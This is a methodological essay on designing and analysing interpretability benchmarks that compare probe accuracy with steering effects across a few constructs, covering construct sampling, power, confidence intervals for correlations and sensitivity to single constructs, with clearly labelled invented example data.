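# Preregistration and Power Simulation for Interpretability Benchmarks, and the Limits of Small Construct Sets

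## What an interpretability benchmark measures and what counts as one observation

Interpretability researchers study how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. An interpretability benchmark is a shared set of tasks, models and scoring rules for comparing these methods, or for checking whether one kind of internal measurement agrees with another. A benchmark can run many thousands of prompts and still include only a handful of the properties researchers want to draw conclusions about, such as sentiment or sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Psychologists call such a property a construct, and many interpretability researchers call it a "concept". When a claim is about constructs in general, the sample size is the number of constructs, so planning the study has to start from that number.

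### Activations, probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token (a word or a piece of a word) as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space specifies how much each number changes relative to the others.

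A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a construct from a model's activations. For sentiment, they would record the activations at one layer as the model reads labelled reviews, train the classifier on some of the reviews and report its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations carry information about the label, but it does not show that the model uses that information. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) therefore advises researchers to use probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter causally.

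What a probe has picked up can also be unclear. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a small example that can be applied to restaurant reviews. One score is 1 when the reviewer liked the service and 0 otherwise. A second score adds 0.5 to the first whenever the reviewer liked the food. The second score is then at least 1 for every reviewer who liked the service and at most 0.5 for every other reviewer. Both scores therefore separate the two groups perfectly, although the second partly measures whether the reviewer liked the food.

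Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while the model is running, and the steering effect is the size of the resulting shift in behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write the operation as h + a‖h‖w, where h is the activations at one layer, w is a direction of length one and a is the steering strength. The choice of layer and strength is the operating point. Strong enough steering will change almost any behaviour and damage unrelated text, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at an equal side effect on neutral sentences. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in each of three models, the direction that best detected the construct was not the one that best steered it.

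A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one wide hidden layer. Researchers train it to reproduce a model's activations using only a few of its many hidden units at a time, hoping that each unit will represent something a person can recognise. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels or predefined list of constructs.

### MIB, a benchmark of methods

Researchers have often compared new interpretability methods with old ones on tests they chose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to replace these tests with a common standard. The benchmark has two tracks.

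In the circuit localization track, a method has to find a circuit, which is a small set of components and connections that accounts for how the model performs a task. To score the circuit, the benchmark replaces the activations outside it with those the model produces on an altered prompt, then measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains. It repeats this at several circuit sizes so that no method scores best because of a lucky choice of size.

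In the causal variable localization track, a method is given a named intermediate quantity, such as the carried 1 in addition, and has to find where the model stores it. For example, the units digits produce a carry in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If the method has found the right place, copying the contents of that place from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. On this variable, the methods scored at chance for one model and barely better for another.

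Both tracks use four tasks: identifying who received an object in a sentence with two names, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) ran an open competition on MIB, and their *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists a further dataset for the second track, on the country, continent and language of cities. Mueller and colleagues count five models. They name four public ones, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and the fifth is presumably the model they trained to contain a known circuit. They also found that the units of sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's own neurons for locating a variable.

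The name-tracking task alone has 40,000 sentences, so researchers can measure precisely how a method does on that task in a given model. Mueller and colleagues also hope to learn which methods tend to be best in general, and for that question the sample is four tasks and five models. They acknowledge that any set of tasks or models will be incomplete.

### A benchmark with six constructs

MIB ranks methods, while other benchmarks compare two measurements. An invented benchmark of the second kind is enough to show most of the statistical difficulties. Suppose a team wants to know whether constructs that are easy to read from a model's activations are also easy to steer. It picks one model and six constructs: sentiment, sycophancy, truthfulness, refusal, formality and toxicity. For each construct it prepares 500 items, each a prompt or a pair of prompts. It trains a probe on separate texts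 and measures the probe's accuracy on the 500 items. It then steers the model on the same items, at an operating point chosen on other texts, and averages the change in behaviour to get one steering effect. The team now has two numbers for each construct, and it asks whether probe accuracy predicts the steering effect.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared 24 narrow constructs, each with about 22 items per class, and found that the more readable ones were much easier to steer in all five models tested. Billa measured readability with the logit lens rather than a trained probe. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers and checks whether the right word already comes out.

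*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports evidence against a tight link between readability and steerability. Of its 72 pairings of a task with a model, 13 could be steered but not read by either the logit lens or a corrected version of it, and only 2 could be read by the logit lens but not steered. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that a probe does best at the layer where the information is complete, while steering does best earlier, when the computation can still be redirected. A weak link in the six-construct benchmark could therefore reflect the choice of layer as much as anything about the constructs.

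### Three thousand measurements, six points

Interpretability benchmark data have levels, which may be nested or crossed. The lowest level is the random seed, the arbitrary starting number for steps such as fitting a probe or sampling text. A new seed repeats the same measurement with different random choices.

| Level | Six-construct example | MIB |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | 5 |
| Constructs (in MIB, tasks) | 6 | 4, plus the city dataset in one track |
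| Items | 500 per construct | from 260 to about 75,000 per task |
| Random seeds | 1 | 3 for the random circuits used as a control |

A benchmark with six constructs and 500 items per construct produces 3,000 probe readings and 3,000 steering readings. To see whether one measurement predicts the other, researchers plot steering effect against probe accuracy, which gives six points, one for each construct. Running the benchmark with five seeds would increase each kind of reading to 15,000 but would not add any points to the plot.

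Adding items makes the position of each point more precise but doesn't add new points. For example, a probe accuracy of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points when measured on 500 independent items, and about 1.1 when measured on 5,000.

Laboratory biologists have long faced this problem. A researcher who takes two blood samples from each of twenty rats has forty samples but a sample size of twenty, because two samples from one rat are not independent. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* uses almost exactly this case. *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* therefore advises taking enough observations within each unit to measure it reasonably well, and putting the remaining effort into more units. The analogy is imperfect, since a biologist assigns rats to treatments and nobody assigns a construct to be readable. But a benchmark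 also has a unit of inference, which is what a second team would have to sample afresh for its replication to be independent. For a claim about whether readable constructs are steerable, that unit is the construct.

### The statistical terms

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 for how closely two measurements move together. Pearson's version measures how near the points lie to a straight line:

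r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the probe accuracy of construct i, yᵢ is its steering effect, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Each sum has six terms, one per construct, and the formula does not include the number 500. Spearman's version applies the same formula to the ranks of the values, so it detects any steady rise, straight or curved. This matters because steering can level off (once a model writes only positive reviews, there is no more sentiment to add), which would bend the line without changing the constructs' order. Billa used Spearman's version and obtained values between 0.86 and 0.91.

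A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study, if its assumptions hold. With only six points, a correlation can be impressively high while its interval is too wide to be of much use. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that researchers who intervene on a model's internals usually report a single number without an interval. It proposes first stating the exact quantity under study, an average score over a specified range of inputs and interventions, and then giving an interval for it. That interval accounts for chance variation in which inputs were sampled, but not in which constructs were chosen. The studies reviewed in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* indicate that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with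 significance tests, though many are still too sure that the interval contains the true value.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no association and the test's other assumptions held. A team that feeds 3,000 readings into a test meant for independent observations can get a tiny p-value even if the readings amount to only six independent observations. A large p-value does not show that an association is absent. When Billa compared steerability across constructs that differed in prompt format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 with a p-value of 0.54, but a strong correlation appeared with better-matched constructs. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to the common misreadings of p-values.

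Power is the probability that a planned test will detect an effect of a stated size. At 80 per cent power, a study misses a real effect of that size one time in five. The team has to calculate power for the six-construct benchmark using a sample size of six. It should do this before paying for any prompts, because extra prompts cannot make up for having too few constructs.

Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses, design and analysis, with a time stamp, before seeing the relevant results. With only six points, changing the layer, switching from Pearson to Spearman or removing one construct can turn a null result into a finding, so readers need to know which choices came first. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, transferred directions between models and found that, in 11 of 12 model pairs, steering kept less of its effect than probing kept of its accuracy. But only three pairs met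 the thresholds for a definite classification that they had set before the evaluation, so they reported the other nine as inconclusive. A preregistration also gives outsiders a dated record to check against the paper.

### Three questions that one dataset can raise

Whether steering towards sycophancy works at all in a given model is a question about a single construct, and 500 items may answer it well. Sadeghi and Becker's finding about probe and steering directions is also about single constructs, established separately for truthfulness and for sentiment. Some correlations are too. Billa also measured readability and steering effect for five constructs at each of the 26 layers of one model, and found within-construct correlations from 0.72 to 0.87. These show that the layers where arithmetic, for example, is readable tend to be the layers where it can be steered, but they don't show whether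 arithmetic is easier to steer than geography.

To find the average steering effect across constructs, the team takes the mean of its six steering effects and does not use probe accuracy. If the team wants to estimate the average for constructs in general, the spread among the six effects limits the precision of that estimate, however precisely the team has measured each one.

Do constructs with higher probe accuracy have larger steering effects? Only this question needs the plot with six points, and answering the other two does not settle it. Steering might work about equally well on all six constructs, which would give a clear effect for each and an average well above zero, but leave almost no variation for probe accuracy to predict. Or steering might backfire on the three constructs with the lowest probe accuracy and succeed on the three with the highest, which would give an average close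 to zero and a strong correlation. How far either pattern would extend beyond the six constructs depends on whether the team treats them as the whole subject of its claim (fixed constructs, in statistical terms) or as a sample from a larger class (random constructs).

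## Deciding which constructs the claim is about

To decide whether its constructs are fixed or random, a team has to write down the estimand, the exact quantity the study tries to estimate, including the population it refers to. "Do readable constructs steer better?" is too vague to be an estimand. For the six-construct benchmark, the team has to name the model, the operating point, the kind of prompt, the summary statistic (say, a Spearman correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect) and the constructs it covers. The choice of constructs determines what the team has to sample, and therefore most of the resources the study will need.

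### Three claims of increasing reach

The narrowest claim is about only the six constructs. Its estimand is the correlation the team would find across them if it could run every prompt of the stated kind. Only the prompts need sampling, because anyone repeating the study would keep the six constructs and write new prompts. A company that wants to monitor exactly these six properties in one model may need no broader claim.

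A wider claim covers a stated class of constructs, such as the behavioural tendencies that developers name in their published model policies. The six constructs are then only examples of the class. The team needs to list the class's members, draw constructs from that list at random, and sample prompts for each one. Anyone repeating the study would make a fresh draw and probably get six different constructs.

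The widest claim is about constructs in general. A construct is any property a researcher decides to measure, so no complete list exists to sample from at random. Support for this claim has to come from agreement among studies of several different classes of construct, together with an explanation of why readable constructs should be easier to steer.

| Claim | What a repeat study would keep | What the team has to sample |
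|---|---|---|
| These six constructs | The six constructs | Prompts for each construct |
| A stated class | The definition of the class | Constructs from a list, then prompts for each |
| Constructs in general | The question | Several classes, then constructs, then prompts |

Models add another level. With one model in the study, all three claims are about that model.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

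Psycholinguists noticed decades ago how easily a researcher can test a few examples and report a result about the whole class. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates this with two possible titles for one imaginary brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second, because few people care about six particular words. The psycholinguist Edmund Coleman had already complained that many studies of verbal behaviour would have "little scientific point" if their conclusions applied only to the words used.

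*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Herbert Clark used in 1973 to explain what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Suppose people do equally well with nouns and verbs on some task, such as spelling. An experimenter who expects nouns to be easier tests participants on a random sample of nouns and verbs and finds a significant advantage for nouns. A colleague who expects the opposite draws different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results may hold up with new participants if each experimenter keeps the same words, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

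Both experimenters drew their words at random, so the mistake is in the analysis. Their tests allowed for chance differences among participants but treated the words as fixed. A short list will usually contain slightly easier nouns or slightly easier verbs by chance, and with enough participants that difference becomes statistically significant. In an interpretability benchmark, constructs correspond to the words and prompts to the participants.

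Ball and colleagues applied the argument to claims about what GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could do. They asked it to count how often a word appeared in a list, using 500 freshly generated lists for each version of the task. With 15-word lists of "mango" and "peach", it answered correctly 61.2 per cent of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6 per cent when the list came first. The usual margin of error for 500 trials is about four percentage points, so luck in the choice of lists cannot explain the difference. With 20-word lists, changing the words to "airedale" and "aspidistra" reduced accuracy from 48.2 to 29.6 per cent. When GPT-4 multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit one, swapping the order of the numbers changed its accuracy from 80 to 69 per cent.

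Reporting that a model "can count" with a given accuracy therefore understates the uncertainty. Ball and colleagues point out that the usual margin of error covers the choice of lists but not the choice of wording or of things to count. They asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning, on tasks they thought might be especially hard for this kind of model. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the accuracy figures are now of historical interest, but a team that writes only one prompt template for each construct still has this problem.

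### Yarkoni's argument and two replies

In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2020) argued that the problem extends across psychology. Psychologists usually state a hypothesis in words and then test it with statistics. Yarkoni wrote that the test bears on the hypothesis only if both refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and in many studies they don't. His main example is the linear mixed model, a kind of regression that can treat several things, such as participants and words, as random samples at once. A researcher who treats only the participants as random has tested a claim about just the words used in the study, even if the paper's title is broader.

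The same mismatch could arise in the six-construct benchmark. The claim "Readable constructs are easier to steer" includes untested constructs, but a p-value that accounts only for variation among prompts applies just to the six the team tested. The team can either sample more constructs and account for variation among them in the analysis, or narrow the claim to those six.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 38 commentaries on the article. One of them, *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021), argues that generalization comes from theories that explain what different cases have in common, and that repeating an observation in many settings doesn't produce such theories. If that is right, a team could spend its whole budget on sampling constructs and still not know why steering works for some of them.

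Billa offers a theory of this kind for readability and steering. In its last step, a language model turns its activations into a score for every next token. If that step is roughly linear, adding a direction to the activations raises the scores of the tokens it points towards. Steering should then work when the direction points towards the intended answer, whatever the construct. This would explain an exception in Billa's data. In Gemma-2-2B, whether a number is odd or even was fairly readable, but steering hardly changed the answer. The steering direction favoured more than 13,000 other tokens over "odd".

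The theory does not explain everything, however. In three models, readability correlated more strongly with steering success (0.86 to 0.90) than did a direct measure of how strongly the direction favours the intended answer (0.73 to 0.84). Billa suggests that readability also reflects how the model organises the construct as a whole. A theory can help a team choose which constructs to test, but the team still has to test them. Testing Billa's suggestion would take more constructs, preferably ones on which the theory could fail.

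*The stimulus-response crisis* (Wilford, Baggs and colleagues, 2022) criticizes psychology's habit of presenting a stimulus and recording a response, and recommends perturbation experiments instead. Steering is a perturbation in the ordinary sense of the word. But a steering benchmark still covers only the constructs its builders chose, so at least in this field, changing the method would not settle which population of constructs the result is about.

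### Why more items cannot replace more constructs

The average steering effect is the simplest case in which to see the cost of a small construct set. Write the steering effect on item j of construct i as

yᵢⱼ = μ + cᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average over the whole class, cᵢ is how far construct i lies from that average, and eᵢⱼ is how far one item lies from its construct's average. Let s_c and s_i be the standard deviations (the typical sizes) of the construct differences and the item differences. The team averages Km readings, from K constructs with m items each, so its result is μ plus the average of the K construct differences plus the average of the Km item differences.

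Averaging n independent draws divides their variance by n. The variance of the team's result is therefore

s_c²/K + s_i²/(Km)

and the standard error, the typical distance between the result and μ, is its square root. Adding items increases m, which appears only in the item term. The construct term stays the same size however many items the team runs. The table uses the illustrative values s_c = 0.20 and s_i = 0.50.

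| Design (illustrative) | Construct term | Item term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 constructs, 100 items each | 0.0067 | 0.0004 | 0.084 |
| 6 constructs, unlimited items | 0.0067 | 0 | 0.082 |
| 24 constructs, 25 items each | 0.0017 | 0.0004 | 0.046 |

When a claim is about the class that the six constructs come from, running an unlimited number of items on those six barely improves the estimate. Spreading the original 600 items over 24 constructs nearly halves the standard error. For a claim about the six constructs alone, variation between constructs no longer adds to the standard error, which is 0.020 with 100 items each. The same data give a standard error four times as large for the class.

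The same illustrative values show how often Coleman's experimenters could find a difference between classes that does not exist. Suppose a team compares six constructs about writing style with six about factual content, using 100 items for each, and the two classes have the same average steering effect. If the differences follow a bell curve, a test at the 5 per cent level that allows only for variation among items would be significant in about 63 per cent of such studies, and in about 83 per cent with 500 items per construct. The extra items make the test more sensitive to chance differences between the two sets of constructs.

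The comparison between 6 and 24 constructs assumes that items are the only cost. But a new construct also needs labelled texts, prompt templates and a way to score the behaviour. If setting up a construct costs C times as much as running an item, the best number of items per construct is (s_i/s_c)√C. With C = 100, that is 25. But 24 constructs of 25 items would then cost two and a half times as much as six constructs of 100. On the budget for the six, the team could run nine constructs of 25 items. This would lower the standard error from 0.084 to 0.075, a much smaller improvement than 24 constructs would give.

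Correlations have the same limit. Even with unlimited items, a correlation across six constructs would vary a great deal from one draw of constructs to the next. Using fewer items also weakens the observed correlation somewhat. With 25 items, the standard error of each construct's steering effect is 0.10, half the spread between constructs. Noise of that size would make a true correlation of 0.60 look like about 0.54, even if the team measured probe accuracy perfectly.

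### Drawing constructs from a list

To draw constructs at random, the team needs a sampling frame, which is a list of every construct it could pick. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that test items should at least be a representative sample of some population, but researchers often choose data because they are available. He advises benchmark builders to map a capability before they write any test, including the tasks that belong to it and its relations to other capabilities. Psychologists can start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad abilities such as reasoning. Interpretability researchers have no such agreed map, so a team will usually have to make its own list.

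The list of constructs should start with a rule that a stranger could apply, such as including every two-way contrast that an English speaker can judge from a short text (formal or informal, for example). Before anyone trains a probe or steers the model, the team could collect candidates from a dictionary of opposites and have two people apply the rule independently. If 120 contrasts remain, the team shuffles them with a recorded random seed and takes the first 24. If it can't measure one of these, it takes the next contrast in the shuffled list and reports the failure, since constructs that are hard to measure may also be hard to steer.

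Stratifying means dividing the list into groups and drawing from each. A team might separate contrasts of style, emotion and factual content, so that an unlucky draw cannot leave one out. Stratifying also improves precision when the groups differ. If differences between groups accounted for half of the variance between constructs, drawing 24 constructs in proportion to the groups' sizes would reduce the standard error in the earlier illustration from 0.046 to 0.035. The team should draw at least two constructs from each group, because it cannot estimate the variation within a group from only one.

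A team that can test only six constructs could also define a smaller class. Drawing K constructs from a class of N multiplies the construct term by 1 − K/N. With the same illustrative values, six constructs drawn from a class of eight, with 100 items each, give a standard error of 0.046, as good as 24 constructs from a very large class. The claim would then cover only eight constructs, but the evidence for it would be much stronger.

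Most teams will be tempted to choose familiar constructs. All six in the invented benchmark are familiar, and Billa lists refusal and truthfulness among the properties that earlier researchers had already steered successfully. A set made up of past successes will overstate the average steering effect. It will also tend to understate the correlation, because it leaves out constructs that are hard to steer.

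The correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect also depends on how widely the chosen constructs vary in probe accuracy, even when the underlying relationship stays the same. For illustration, suppose that steering effects rise with probe accuracy along a straight line, with even scatter around it, and that the correlation across the whole class is 0.50. If the chosen constructs have only half the class's spread in probe accuracy, the expected correlation falls to about 0.28. If the team picks very easy and very hard constructs, so that the spread doubles, it rises to about 0.76.

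Matching constructs carefully doesn't remove the danger. In *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, Liben-Nowell, Strand and colleagues (2019) used recognition scores for 1,081 spoken words, each played over background chatter to about 30 listeners. For properties such as how many similar-sounding words a word has, they looked for 50 words with low values and 50 with high values that matched on other relevant properties. When they consulted the scores while choosing words, they could find matched groups that showed a strong positive effect and others that showed a strong negative one.

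Researchers normally choose their words before they have the scores, so such extreme reversals should be rare. But when Liben-Nowell and colleagues chose matched groups at random, the comparison often missed effects present in the full set. Regression on a subset of the words detected more of these effects. It used the whole range of each property instead of splitting it into low and high.

### Billa's two sets of constructs

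The correlation Billa found depended heavily on which constructs were in the set. It was 0.18 across a varied core set, but at least 0.86 in all five models across a better-matched set. The core set has five broad families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences (such as days of the week), word transformations (such as opposites) and analogies. Billa then built narrower families, each with two possible one-token answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "hot" and "cold".

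Billa does not state how many points the figure of 0.18 was computed from. Five points, one for each core family, would give a p-value of about 0.77, but the reported p-value of 0.54 implies about 14 points. The extra points might come from several models or from additional families.

The number of narrower families appears as both 25 and 24 because Billa built 25, but the one that contrasts "edible" with "inedible" has no steering result, which leaves 24 for Gemma-2-2B. The other four models have 23 each. Pythia-2.8B lacks the edible family and the one that contrasts mammals with birds, because it splits "inedible" and "mammal" into more than one token.

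According to Billa, the jump from 0.18 to 0.86 or more occurred because the new families removed confounds, meaning other differences that had hidden the relationship. The core families varied in prompt format, in the number of possible answers and in the number of prompts available for steering. Billa calculated each steering direction by comparing prompts that had a chosen answer with prompts that didn't. Arithmetic had 74 prompts with the chosen answer, word transformations had four and analogies had three. A direction based on three prompts could easily be poor, however steerable the construct is.

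The result may also depend on which constructs were chosen. The new families belong to a much narrower class than the old ones, and although Billa gives the rules that each family follows, the 25 were not drawn from a list. The set also includes many constructs at the bottom of the range. In Gemma-2-2B, eight of the 24 had a readability below 0.05, and steering raised the probability of the intended answer by less than one percentage point for all eight. Billa acknowledges that such cases raise the correlation.

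Restricting the comparison to families with readability above 0.1 lowered the correlation to 0.52 across 12 families in Gemma-2-2B and to 0.50 across nine in Pythia-2.8B. In the other three models it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93. With so few families, chance alone could account for the gap between 0.52 and the original 0.18 in Gemma-2-2B. The agreement among models is also less reassuring than it looks, because all five were tested on nearly the same families, so their results depend on the same choice of constructs.

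Both explanations are probably partly true. The core families differed enough to hide a real relationship, and in three models the correlation was still strong without the least readable constructs. But nobody can tell from these data how much of the increase came from better measurement and how much from a narrower class. A team could find out by drawing new two-answer families at random from a list, or by testing far more than five varied families, enough to adjust for format and number of answers.

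The 0.18 figure, though weak, may be more relevant to the six-construct benchmark. Sycophancy, refusal and formality need different prompts and different ways of scoring behaviour, so they resemble the core families more than the matched ones. Only sentiment appears in both the invented benchmark and Billa's matched set. In Gemma-2-2B, sentiment had a readability of 0.13, and steering raised the probability of the intended answer by about two percentage points.

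## How little a correlation across a few constructs can show

Few teams choose their constructs at random. But even if the constructs in the six-construct benchmark were a random sample from a large class, the correlation between probe accuracy and steering effect across those six would be a poor guide to the correlation across the whole class, because correlations from so few points vary a great deal by chance.

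*Concentration inequalities for the sample correlation coefficient* (2024) reports a simulation of 10,000 samples, each containing ten pairs of unrelated numbers drawn from normal distributions. The true correlation was zero, but the observed correlations had a standard deviation of 0.33. In general, the standard deviation for K unrelated pairs is 1/√(K−1), which is 0.45 for six constructs. With six unrelated pairs, the observed correlation is above 0.50 or below −0.50 about 31 per cent of the time.

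### The Fisher interval

A correlation can't exceed 1. When the true value is high, sample correlations therefore bunch up just below 1 and trail off towards zero, and the usual interval of two standard errors on either side does not fit them. The Fisher transformation solves this by stretching the scale near its ends:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

If the pairs come from a two-dimensional bell curve, z is roughly normally distributed around the transformed true correlation, with a standard error of 1/√(K−3). To get a 95 per cent interval, the team transforms r, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts both ends back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1).

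Suppose the team observes a correlation of 0.80 across six constructs. Then z is 1.10 and the standard error is 1/√3, or 0.58. The interval for z runs from −0.03 to 2.23, which converts back to a correlation between −0.03 and 0.98. The correlation across the whole class might be anywhere from about zero to almost perfect. The formula does not include the number of items per construct.

| Constructs | 95% interval around an observed r of 0.80 | Smallest significant r (two-sided 5%) | Least exaggeration of a true r of 0.30 |
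|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 | 0.88 | 2.9 times |
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 | 0.81 | 2.7 times |
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 | 0.71 | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.63 | 2.1 times |
| 24 | 0.59 to 0.91 | 0.40 | 1.3 times |

### The smallest correlation that can be significant

The third column of the table lists what *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* calls the critical effect size, the smallest effect that can reach significance with a given sample size, test and threshold. For a Pearson correlation, the standard test computes

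t = r√(K − 2)/√(1 − r²)

and compares it with a t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom. For six constructs the resulting p-value simplifies to 1 − 1.5|r| + 0.5|r|³, so anyone can check a published figure with a pocket calculator. A correlation of 0.80 gives 0.056 and just misses significance.

The team can use these values before running any prompts. If it expects a true correlation of about 0.50, it can see that a study of six constructs would give a non-significant result even if it estimated that correlation exactly. An estimate of 0.50 is significant only with at least 16 constructs, and a good chance of getting a significant result requires more than 16.

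The test assumes that the data follow a bell curve, and six points are too few to check that. Spearman's correlation avoids this assumption because it uses only the order of the constructs, and when K is small the team can work out its p-value by counting orderings. If probe accuracy and steering effect are unrelated, every ordering of the constructs by steering effect is equally likely.

Four constructs have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orderings. One matches the ordering by probe accuracy and one reverses it, so a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. A two-sided test of a Spearman correlation across four constructs therefore can't reach significance at the 0.05 level. If the team had committed in advance to a one-sided test, a perfect match would have a p-value of 1/24, or 0.042.

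Five constructs can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match between two rankings has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. Swapping one pair of neighbours lowers the rank correlation to 0.90. Four orderings differ from the perfect one by a single such swap. Counting these four, the perfect ordering and the reversals of all five gives ten orderings, so the p-value rises to 10/120, or 0.083. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal has a p-value below 0.05.

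With six constructs, two rankings can differ slightly and still correlate significantly at the 0.05 level. Of the 720 possible orderings, one matches perfectly, five have one swapped pair of neighbours and six have two separate swapped pairs. Including the reverse of each gives 24 orderings, so a correlation of 0.89 has a p-value of 0.033. The next lower correlation, 0.83, has a p-value of 0.058.

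### Exaggeration and sign errors

A high threshold for significance also selects for overestimates. Suppose the true correlation across the class is 0.30. With six constructs, only a correlation above 0.81 counts as a significant positive result, so every such result is at least 2.7 times the true value.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposed two measures of this problem. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The Type S (sign) error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. To calculate them, researchers choose a plausible true effect from evidence outside the study, imagine repeating the study many times and look only at the significant results.

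With six constructs and a true correlation of 0.30, power is about 9 per cent. The exaggeration ratio is about 2.9, and about 8 per cent of the significant results are negative. Gelman and Carlin found, for normally distributed estimates, that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50 per cent and sign errors when it is below 10 per cent, so the six-construct benchmark would have both problems.

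Their main example shows that even a large sample can be too small. A survey of 2,972 people found that the most attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child (p = 0.015). Other research on birth ratios suggested that any true difference would be well under one percentage point. If it were 0.3 points, significant results from a survey of that size would exaggerate the difference 25 times on average, and about 40 per cent of them would have the wrong sign.

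Some statisticians do not find these measures useful. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, two of whose authors had earlier promoted them, recommends testing against the smallest effect that would matter and reporting the critical effect size. It notes that a properly conducted two-sided test at the 5 per cent level finds a significant effect in the wrong direction at most 2.5 per cent of the time, however low its power. It also objects that a sceptic can make any published result look unreliable by assuming a tiny true effect. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, called the measures imperfect but "a step forward", and said he would not typically use them because he prefers not to summarise results by their significance.

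The 2.5 per cent limit is compatible with the 8 per cent in the illustration because the first is a share of all studies and the second is a share of the significant ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of the imagined six-construct studies would find a significant negative correlation, but so few would find anything significant that these make up 8 per cent of the significant results. The critics are right that low power doesn't by itself make a significant result's direction doubtful, provided the test's assumptions hold and the team chose the analysis in advance. But a team that wants to know how strongly readability predicts steerability also needs the size of the correlation, which a significant result from so few constructs will unavoidably exaggerate. The minimum exaggeration is the critical correlation divided by a plausible true one.

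### A correlation that depends on one construct

Suppose the team now runs the six-construct benchmark and gets these results. All the numbers are invented.

| Construct (illustrative data) | Probe accuracy | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Truthfulness | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Refusal | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Formality | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Sentiment | 0.97 | 0.48 |

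The Pearson correlation is 0.93, with a p-value of about 0.008 and a Fisher interval from 0.47 to 0.99. Most readers would conclude from these figures alone that readable constructs are easier to steer.

A leave-one-out check recalculates the correlation with each construct removed in turn. Removing sentiment changes it to −0.02, with an interval from −0.89 to 0.88, while removing any of the other five leaves it between 0.92 and 0.97. Sentiment lies so far from both averages that it supplies 83 per cent of the sum in the numerator of Pearson's formula. Spearman's correlation is much less sensitive to one extreme value because it uses ranks, and sentiment ranks first whether its steering effect is 0.48 or 0.16. Spearman's correlation across all six constructs is 0.37, with an exact p-value of about 0.50.

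The team can also apply the counting method to the Pearson correlation by reassigning the six steering effects to the six constructs in all 720 ways and recalculating r each time. In 65 arrangements, r is at least as high as the observed 0.93, which gives a p-value of 0.09 instead of 0.008. The p-value is larger because any arrangement in which sentiment keeps its steering effect of 0.48 has a high correlation, and this happens by chance one time in six. The p-value of 0.008 depended on assuming a bell curve, under which a construct as extreme as sentiment would be very unlikely.

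The remaining five constructs don't rule out a relationship, because their probe accuracies span only nine percentage points and even a real trend would be hard to see in that range. Steering may work well only on highly readable constructs, in which case sentiment is the most informative of the six. Or sentiment may be easy both to read and to steer for a reason specific to it, perhaps because opinionated reviews are common in training data. To tell these explanations apart, the team would need more constructs with probe accuracies above 0.80, including several close to 0.97.

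### Noise in the measurements

So far, the calculations have taken the six pairs of values at face value. Measurement noise usually weakens a correlation, an effect known as attenuation. It depends on each measurement's reliability, which is the share of the variance between constructs that reflects real differences between them. If the errors in the two measurements are independent,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

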